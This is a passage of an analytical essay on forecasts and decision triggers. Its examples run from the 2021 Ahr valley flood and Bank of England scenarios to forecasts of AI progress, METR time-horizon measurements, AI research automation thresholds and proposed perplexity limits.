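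False alarms are harder to judge. The 2020 alarm was followed by a severe flood, but one correct alarm is too few to show how often alarms are false. If a trigger is set for a flood that happens once in five years, it will take about 50 years to see ten such floods. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the false alarm rate by running today's models on past weather, which assumes that the river will keep behaving as it did.

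The two stages reduce the harm from a wrong forecast, much as the graded signals that Haasnoot and colleagues propose would, because the fund holds back most of the money until the five-day forecast. Cash also wastes less than most responses when no flood comes, because the family still has the money. The main loss is to whoever runs the fund, which may be empty when a flood does come.

### The Ahr valley, July 2021

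The Ahr is a small tributary of the Rhine in western Germany. On the night of 14 July 2021 it rose higher than anyone alive had seen, and more than 130 people died in the valley. The European Flood Awareness System, which sends forecasts to national authorities, had issued its first notice for the Rhine basin on 10 July. Over the following days the German weather service had predicted extreme rain in the region.

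Those early forecasts were not precise enough to show which valley would be hit hardest, but the local ones were. The previous record at the Altenahr gauge was 3.71 metres, in 2016. By mid-afternoon on 14 July 2021, the state's forecasters expected more than 5 metres. In the early evening they cut their forecast to about 4 metres, then raised it to nearly 7. The flood destroyed the gauge, and the actual peak was probably around 10 metres. Shortly after 11 pm, the district told people near the river to leave their homes. A few hours later, 12 residents of a home for disabled people drowned in Sinzig, at the lower end of the valley.

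The forecasts were too low all day, and lowering them in the early evening may have reassured people just as they were deciding whether to act. The flood maps also understated the danger. They relied on gauge records that began in 1947, so they left out the disasters of 1804 and 1910, and officials planning from them were preparing for a much smaller flood.

Even so, the afternoon forecast was good enough to act on. A level of 5 metres was far above the record, and moving upstairs or uphill for a night is a small burden compared with losing lives. With a cost-loss ratio that low, the district should have acted on even a modest chance of such a flood. It ordered people to leave about seven hours after that forecast, and did not do so immediately even when later, more accurate forecasts reached nearly 7 metres. A better forecast might have frightened officials into moving sooner, but an agreed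 trigger, such as a forecast above the old record, would have left them less to decide.

Warnings also failed to reach some people and had little effect on others. Thieken and colleagues surveyed some 1,300 residents of the flooded regions for *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (2023). Around a third had received no warning. Of those who had, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. These people had a forecast but were still surprised, in the sense that they had no response ready.

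Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the head of the district for negligent homicide but closed the case in 2024 without charges, because they could not establish with enough certainty that an earlier warning would have saved particular lives. Evaluators face the same difficulty in establishing what a warning would have changed.

### The Bank of England and its fan charts

Central banks forecast because interest rates, their main tool, act slowly. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets rates to keep inflation at 2%, and a change has its largest effect on inflation over the next one or two years. From 1996 the Bank published its forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands around a central projection show the range of likely outcomes and widen with time.

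After the Bank of England failed to foresee the surge in inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to his April 2024 report, say its main recommendations included retiring the fan chart, using more scenarios and giving less emphasis to the central forecast.

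Bernanke found that the Bank of England's forecasting record was similar to those of other central banks and private forecasters in Britain, as the Bank notes in its reply to his review (Bank of England, 2024). He criticised how the Bank used its forecasts, arguing that fan charts had not worked as a way to tell the public about risks. A fan chart's band shows that inflation might be higher than expected, but not why, or what the Bank would do about it. A scenario can show both, and it can also help committee members explain how they disagree.

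Later analysis by the Bank partly supports him. *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech by the committee member Alan Taylor, describes the Bank's study of its worst miss, the August 2021 forecast for inflation at the end of 2022. Much of the error came from energy prices and other global factors. With the actual energy prices in their models, forecasters would have predicted much of the inflation. A better model of the British economy would have helped little, but a scenario with very expensive gas might have helped if someone had written one and the committee had taken it seriously.

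The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations but has not fully followed the one on fan charts. According to *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025), it has kept a central projection and, for now, the fan charts. The Bank bases the charts on past forecast errors, and the committee no longer adjusts them by judgement. The Bank describes the balance of risks in words and publishes scenarios where they seem useful. It had already published a few, including one in August 2022 about persistent inflation. Since November 2025, each committee member has also explained their vote in the minutes.

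The new approach had its first hard test within months. In February 2026 the Bank forecast that inflation would be back at 2.0% in April. Then the conflict in the Middle East pushed oil from $64 a barrel to about $100, and April's inflation was 2.8%. In the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April, the central projection was gone. Three scenarios took its place, all assuming that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected:

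| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on rises in wages and other prices | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fall back as markets expect | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Similar peak, slower fall | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Much higher for a long time | Strong | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

The committee voted 8–1 to leave the interest rate at 3.75%. It said that it would resist inflation more strongly if the knock-on effects looked larger than it had judged, and less strongly if they looked smaller. The report lists signposts (things to watch), such as how attentive households are to rising prices, but no triggers (levels at which the committee would act). The committee has little need for a trigger to reopen the decision, because it meets eight times a year.

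The committee may not have time to wait for clear evidence. Taylor ran all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of knock-on effect, and found that the strength of the knock-on effects makes little difference to inflation in the first 12 months and matters mostly in the second and third years. A committee that waited for clear evidence would start a year late, and its rate rise would then take another year or two to have most of its effect. Frequent meetings do not solve this, so the committee has to judge early how likely scenario C is, and the report gives no probability for it.

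This is Taylor's main complaint, and he makes a strong case for the central forecast. He argues that every scenario is a departure from something, so the staff must have a central case in mind even if they do not print it. If that case is biased, the scenarios will be biased too. The forecasts made from February 2025 onwards had overpredicted inflation for a year. On the bands, he says that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". He would like the Bank to give some guidance on probabilities. By his own estimates, scenarios A and B are near the middle of the range, while C has energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what traders in energy options thought possible. Readers of the April report could easily have taken B for the forecast because it was in the middle.

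Taylor also calculated the forecast that the Bank would have published under its usual method, and it lies between A and B. So the old approach would have shown much the same likely path but left out the vivid version of the bad one. Nobody knows whether the committee would have voted differently.

### Putting weights on scenarios

Other central banks have also made more use of scenarios. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 25 central banks in which the share using them rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025. In April 2025, when US tariffs were unpredictable, the Bank of Canada published two scenarios instead of a forecast and did not say which was more likely. Armenia's central bank has permanently stopped using a single forecast.

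Adrian and colleagues think that banks should not have to choose between scenarios and probabilistic forecasts. Staff at the Federal Reserve have printed both in the same briefing for years without connecting them. The method for connecting them, first set out in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), works like this:

1. Write the central forecast and each scenario as a full set of probabilities for, say, next year's growth. If a scenario is only a single path, borrow the spread of the central forecast and move it to the scenario's figure.
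2. Choose a separate probabilistic forecast as the reference. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or expert judgement.
3. Mix the central forecast and the scenarios in proportions that add up to 1, and find the mixture closest to the reference. No scenario may get more weight than the central forecast.
4. Look at the remaining gap. A large one means that the scenarios, taken together, miss something that the reference contains.

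If p(y) is the probability density that the reference gives to an outcome y, and f(y) is the density that the mixture gives it, the measure of closeness is

$$\int \frac{f(y)\,p(y)}{f(y)+p(y)}\,dy$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two are identical.

As a simplified example, suppose the central forecast gives a 10% chance of recession and a credit-crunch scenario gives 60%. If the reference probability is 25%, a mixture of 70% central forecast and 30% credit crunch matches it, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25. If the reference probability is 7%, no mixture can go that low, so the credit crunch gets almost no weight and a gap remains.

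The 30% is usually not the probability of a credit crunch. The 25% in the reference might reflect its makers' worries about oil rather than credit. The weights are true probabilities only if all the forecasts come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping, and real sets of scenarios don't meet the second condition.

Adrian and colleagues tried the method on the Fed's scenarios from December 2007, the month the Great Recession began. They used two references that existed at the time, one from staff at the New York Fed, who dealt with the big banks every day, and the other from a long-running survey of professional forecasters.

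| | New York Fed as reference | Survey as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the economy would shrink in 2008 | 25% | 7% |
| Weight on the central forecast | 24% | 31% |
| Weight on "credit crunch" | 24% | 1% |
| Weight on "greater housing correction" | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on two optimistic scenarios together | 48% | 63% |
| Match with the reference (100 is perfect) | 69 | 75 |

The housing scenario received a weight of 1% just before the American housing market collapsed. Its weight was low because its growth figure was so close to the central forecast that it added nothing to the mixture. Anyone who read the weights as probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk in the housing market.

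The gap was more useful. Against the New York Fed's forecast, the match was poor because even the credit-crunch scenario was too mild. All the scenarios came from one model, which had no bank runs or fire sales in it. A committee told this in December 2007 would have had a good reason to ask for a worse scenario. But the warning depended entirely on the reference. Against the survey, the same calculation suggested that the scenarios were not optimistic enough. (One of the optimistic scenarios alone matched the survey better than the best permitted mixture did, at 83 against 75, so the rule protecting the central forecast has a price too.)

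The method therefore gives good advice only if somebody already has a good estimate of the chance of disaster, which supports the rival view that precision matters. Under deep uncertainty, people will disagree about the reference. Adrian and colleagues propose doing the calculation with each reference and reporting the range of weights. For 2007, that means telling a committee that the weight on a credit crunch is between 1% and 24%, which at least shows the members what they are disagreeing about.

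For December 2018, a calmer time, the scenarios matched one reference, a New York Fed series, almost perfectly, at 96. The New York Fed first published that series in 2023 and calculated the earlier values retrospectively, so nobody had it in 2018. When Adrian and colleagues considered inflation together with growth, the match fell to 80. They have tested their method on two dates and one country's scenarios, and they do not claim that it would have changed an interest rate. Bank of England staff have since applied it to the three scenarios of April 2026 and found that the scenarios captured about 87% of the inflation risk that British firms reported in a survey.

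### Scenarios in company reports

Outside central banks, it is often hard to tell whether scenarios affect decisions. Ciftci and Pollard (2026) of Lancaster University, in *Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice*, collected 478 reports that organisations had published since 2022 under a voluntary framework for disclosing their dependence on nature. Only 127 contained scenarios about nature. The researchers studied 29 of the better ones closely, and even in these the results were not always clearly connected to management decisions.

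Too many of the organisations described their existing goals and seemed to be repackaging old work to meet a new reporting requirement. They typically used two scenarios, often climate scenarios with a little nature added. Some responded by promising not to buy from deforested land. Ciftci and Pollard consider that a sensible rule for suppliers but not a response to the many ways an ecosystem can change.

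The 29 were chosen for their quality, so they are a poor guide to the average, and the link to decisions is probably weaker in the other 98. Companies also choose what to report. A company might cancel a plantation after a scenario exercise and never mention it, or publish an impressive chapter on scenarios without having changed anything. Ciftci and Pollard expect scenarios to influence strategy more as the practice matures, provided that companies rethink how they set targets and manage risk.

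## Forecasts of AI progress and the plans that depend on them

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no past cases to learn from, whereas river forecasters have records of past floods and the Bank of England has records of past inflation. Sarma and colleagues therefore can't say whose predicted dates to trust, and much of their RAND study is about what a government can do without a reliable date.

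### Dates that keep moving

Several forecasting methods now give earlier dates for advanced AI than they used to. In surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, now have central estimates in the 2030s.

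Sarma and colleagues rate the direction of this shift as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. But the researchers note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

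The dates also depend heavily on the question. The survey's two median dates, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart, and rewording a question without changing its meaning can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. An AI system that is better than people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

Nobody can score these forecasts until AGI arrives. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 older predictions about AI and could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. AGI forecasters also have no earlier case to study, whereas the specialists who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons 25 years ahead could study countries that had already built the bomb.

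(Sarma and colleagues had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do most of the drafting, then checked and revised the text themselves. That is an odd choice for a study that wants forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies they study.)

### Policies that need a date and policies that don't

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having on any timeline, even if AGI comes through a technique nobody has invented yet. These include technical experts inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate. Others make sense only on one timeline, such as the wait-and-see policy on jobs, or aggressive near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions explicitly and plan how they will reassess them.

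They also match each area of policy to the kind of evidence that should prompt action:

| Area | When to act | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before its release | Officials need access to unreleased systems |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training of specialists | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Stopping and starting wastes money |
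| Jobs and wages | When economic effects appear | The support schemes take years to set up |

For security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, so the early end of a forecast is the useful part. For an official who has to be ready for 2028, whether that date has a 2% or a 20% chance matters far more than whether the median is 2035 or 2047. That chance is also the hardest part of the forecast to get right, because it concerns an unlikely outcome with no past cases.

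A common argument for assuming short timelines is that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. If AGI takes until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will still have its experts and evaluation laboratories. Sarma and colleagues reply that premature rules can also do harm by favouring large companies over start-ups and discouraging research, and that nobody can count the inventions never attempted as a result. The argument can also justify almost any amount of precaution. These objections apply much more to restrictions than to hiring experts, which is why hiring experts is on the list of policies for any timeline.

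Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they propose would not be ready in that case, and conclude that governments should start immediately and favour measures they can carry out quickly. The expected date of AGI therefore still matters, at least for choosing between quick and slow measures.

### Two triggers and the numbers beside them

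The RAND study gives two examples of when governments should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines: if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

The closest measure to the software trigger comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

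A two-week project takes one person about 80 working hours, so a time horizon of 27 hours is about a third of that. If the trend held, models would reach 80 hours in under six months, but that would not by itself mean that the trigger had been met.

One problem with the RAND trigger is that it doesn't specify a success rate, so two officials could read the same test result and disagree about whether it counts. A model that fails half the time on parts of a project can't reliably complete the whole. If a project consists of three 27-hour pieces and a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, the whole project succeeds one time in eight, assuming the failures are independent and nobody repairs them.

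The kind of task also matters. The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, while a real project includes deciding what to build. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

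Data from inside the AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder still. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most in OpenAI's own research, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. The same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models.

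Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two kinds of data at a success rate of 80%. He calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks the same models manage at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These ratios depend on converting scores from another index into METR's hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. People have completed METR's tasks, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But even if the true ratio were 10, a trigger about real projects would be much further off than the 27-hour figure suggests.

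Extrapolating the trend is also difficult because equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally easy for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Beyond 30 minutes, equal multiples were close to equal steps, so this finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent months.

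The trigger about research looks easier to check, because Anthropic has published a percentage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

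Whether this meets the RAND trigger depends on what "substantially automated" means:

| Reading of "substantially automated" | Share in August 2026 | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| AI works alone, with no human involvement | 0% | No |
| AI leads and a person supervises | 26% | No |
| AI at least collaborates | Over 90% | Yes |

The middle reading is the most natural. Even on that reading, the figure covers only one company and counts kinds of work without weighting them by importance. It also comes from the company's model assessing its own contribution, so an outside auditor might get a different number.

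The speed at which the share is changing is probably more informative than its current level. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass half in February 2027, and a ministry that checked once a year could see under 1% at one check and over 50% at the next.

The RAND triggers only call for a review, which is a small burden on a government compared with the harm of being badly wrong about the timeline. With a cost-loss ratio that low, acting on a weak signal makes sense. Officials could reasonably hold the review now, without first settling what "substantially" means.

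### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Triggers are harder to handle when crossing them has consequences for a company. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the dispute in 2026 was about whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version of the document had a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the company had plausibly passed twofold overall. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

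In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

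A threshold of two is in the middle of that range. As with the decision to make the Afsluitdijk smaller, there may be no trigger that keeps both false alarms and missed changes rare. A company that waits for proof of a doubling could wait a long time, but if it acts on the first estimate above two, it might act unnecessarily.

The public can't judge either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The public also learned of the dispute almost four months after the models existed. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI could complete would have doubled in that time.

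### How quickly the indicators aged

The RAND study includes a table of things for governments to watch, with a column for the current state of each. The entry for reasoning on unfamiliar problems lists AI models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet and colleagues designed so that memorising past answers would not help. In the preceding chapter, Sarma and colleagues report that by 20 February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. This entry was out of date by the time the study appeared.

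When Chollet and colleagues presented the test in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. After 18 months, the test was almost useless for distinguishing between the best models.

Older tests stayed useful for longer. On MMLU, which covers knowledge of 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human expert score of around 90%. Part of a gain like this may come from models having seen the questions in training. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time. A company can also raise a model's score by tuning it to a particular test.

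A higher score on a saturated benchmark is still evidence that one model is better than another, but it is poor evidence of how much better, because a few more points may reflect a trivial improvement or a large one. A planner who sets a trigger at 90% cannot know in advance how much improvement that score will represent.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with hidden or frequently replaced questions, and monitoring similar to how traders follow markets. Their table supports this advice. If a signpost can go from 3% to 96% between two reviews, planners need either more frequent reviews or someone with the authority to call a review early. The Thames planners could check their signposts every five years because the sea had never risen that fast.

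### What forecasters expected

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI, but forecasters have predicted many smaller AI milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for superforecasters and for specialists in subjects such as AI, and later scored the answers that had come due. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened by 2025:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
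|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists gave each of these outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters did, but both groups were usually surprised. If preparing for AI that could solve Olympiad problems cost a school 5% of the possible loss, the school would have prepared based on the specialists' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

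The table contains only things that happened, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too. Still, the errors seem to be part of a pattern. The institute's chief executive says that experts and superforecasters often underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. One exception is experiments that measure how much AI helps people with their work. The institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly, partly to find out which forecasters of AI deserve trust. Finding out will take some years of resolved questions, and the forecasters who do best on benchmarks may not do best on questions about jobs or accidents.

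Forecasters who expected rapid progress have been surprised too. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over its own development. By January 2026 he had moved his estimate for AGI from around 2027 to around 2030, which Sarma and colleagues cite as a healthy response to evidence. In August the AI Futures Project issued new forecasts from its model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

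Then METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, and the group calculated that it implied a factor of 1.7. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all of the forecasters moved to 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher". That is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its automated ones. They tried several methods, of which these are some:

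| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a factor of 1.7 now | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods use data from one company, much of it the company's own estimates. If the true figure is nearer the bottom of METR's range, most of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, and they could not establish why their model had been wrong.

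The episode fits the claim that forecasts are useful for showing when to think again. Because the group had published a probability, it could tell within three months that something was wrong with its model. The episode is a worse example of forecasts reducing surprise, since the people who had thought hardest about rapid progress had put the chance of this much progress below one in 25.

### Limits that apply automatically

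Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers but doubt that automatic "trip wires" would work, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute them in real time, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. A trigger for a review avoids much of this trouble because it commits nobody to a particular response. But a review can end without action. In the Ahr valley, officials with room for judgement hesitated, and an agreed rule might have moved people uphill hours earlier.

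On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Each limit would work somewhat like a trip wire, because a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

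A language model reads a text word by word (strictly, in fragments of words) and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the actual words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A model that gives each actual word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four words. Raising the probability to 50% lowers the perplexity to 2, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average logarithmic score, which is proper, meaning that misreporting probabilities does not improve the expected score.

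A company can still improve the number, or keep it from improving, in other ways. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December 2026 that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A company could stop at the agreed perplexity and add ability at that stage with little effect on the official number.

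The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on a hidden sample of its own code, which no competitor can check. If companies used a public text instead, they could train on very similar text. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and might prefer a measure on which it looks better, but his objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly, while many benchmarks soon reach their maximum. But its rate of change can shift. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

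If governments had set a limit in 2025 that was 0.1 below the best model's figure, the trend at the time would have led them to expect about four and a half years to prepare safeguards. At the new rate, they would have had less than eight months. As with the city's sea barrier, a safe trigger has to allow for the fastest plausible change over the whole response time. The city knew roughly how fast the sea could rise, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

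Automatic triggers worked in Bangladesh partly because the families waiting for cash could not change the level of the Jamuna River. AI companies build the systems being measured, and a trigger would restrict them. An automatic limit therefore needs an independent tester and several measures, so that a company that keeps its score low on one will still score high on another. This is more expensive than publishing a number, and companies would have to give the tester the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR, with fewer redactions.

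### Forecasts that change what they predict

People who act on forecasts of AI can also affect whether those forecasts come true. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. The chip industry adopted it as a timetable, and Moore called it more or less "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to fall behind if their chips improved more slowly than it predicted. Optimistic forecasts of AI can likewise speed up progress by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can slow it.

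Some AI forecasts are close to being plans. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had met the goal on time. By an intern it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An outsider who had bet on the September date would have been right, but mainly because they knew what OpenAI was trying to do. OpenAI also chose the definition and did the measuring, so the success is weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast AI that no company has promised.

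Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, hope their forecast of 2027 turns out to be wrong. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they published it to argue for one. If companies do slow down and the forecast events don't happen in 2027, a critic could call the forecast a failure, while its makers could say it worked as an argument. Nobody could then score it unless Lifland and colleagues had also forecast what would happen with a slowdown. Anthropic similarly expects its own measures to shift if companies agree to go more slowly.

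Governments influence the outcomes they want forecast more than most users of forecasts do. A city can treat the sea level as given, but a government that funds, restricts or buys AI will affect when AGI arrives. From a forecast that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some date, ministers can't tell whether a particular policy would make it 10% or 30%, so Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. AI forecasting systems still handled such questions poorly when researchers tested them.

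Recht (2026) draws a more radical conclusion in *Beyond the Forecast*, based on teaching a course on the subject. He argues that the important choices come before any forecasting, when someone decides what to count and how to score it, and that the method is more or less mechanical after that. He thinks people do better by imagining what might happen and planning their response. He is right that a well-scored forecast of the wrong thing is useless, but he is too dismissive of forecasting's record. He says that epidemic forecasting could not cope with the COVID pandemic, yet allocating hospital supplies by the combined forecast of American research teams worked about 16% better than allocating them by population.

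### The quarrel over whether anyone uses forecasts

In 2026 the donors who had paid for much of this work argued about whether it had achieved anything. Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved by malaria nets as results of other grants, but he knew of no forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered.

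Abramovitch argued that forecasters had a tool and were looking for a use for it. If decision-makers found forecasts useful, he would expect money to go to teams working on important questions, but most of it had gone to platforms and software. Commercial prediction markets had grown enormously by taking bets on basketball and the price of bitcoin. In his view, forecasting survived on grants because the movement's members enjoyed it.

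The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied with examples. He said that the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need more safeguards, and that it had advised senior American national security officials, but that he could not share most of the details. His clearest public example is the 2022 tournament. Participants expected AI systems to reach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and found that progress on those benchmarks did little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. The institute's funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told the institute that this played a part in the funder's decision to fund better benchmarks, and its public call for proposals cites the tournament.

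That example supports the RAND argument fairly well. The tournament's forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress, yet a funder learned from their answers that its instruments would soon be useless. But the person who made the decision was a donor to forecasting, and nobody has shown that the new benchmarks led to better policy.

The confidential examples are hard to weigh because outsiders can't tell whether an agency changed a decision or only heard a presentation. Officials have good reasons for keeping security advice secret, and the institute has shown the details to its funders. But those funders had already decided to pay for the work, so they are not the most sceptical audience. Abramovitch pointed out that it is difficult to persuade people whose jobs depend on the opposite view, but his own reputation would gain if forecasting proved useful. The chief executive also acknowledged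 that the institute's impact was far from what he had hoped for and said he was uncertain how much it would have.

Other participants objected that influence is not necessarily good. One suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk could have made the companies' safety policies worse. Another noted that very little of the institute's defence would be left without its AI examples. The chief executive accepted that comparison and said that most of the institute's funding had gone to AI. The institute should therefore be compared with other ways of spending money on AI safety and policy, a harder test than being better than nothing.

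The most specific criticism came from a former senior Treasury adviser who directs the Swift Centre, a British organisation that trains officials in forecasting. In his experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so forecasters give them precise answers to questions they never asked. Some ministers he worked with could not read a graph properly, and a civil servant would probably have removed a percentage given without explanation before it reached them. He added that Britain had closed its government forecasting market and American intelligence had ended its own.

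He thinks numbers are most useful for exposing disagreement. People in a meeting can all agree that something is "likely", and without numbers they won't learn that two of them are 40 percentage points apart. Nobody in such a meeting cares whether a forecaster is 2% more accurate than a rival, so the numbers needn't be very precise. This fits the evidence from the Good Judgment Project, where rounding forecasts to seven levels of probability kept most forecasters' accuracy, while rounding to two lost much of it.

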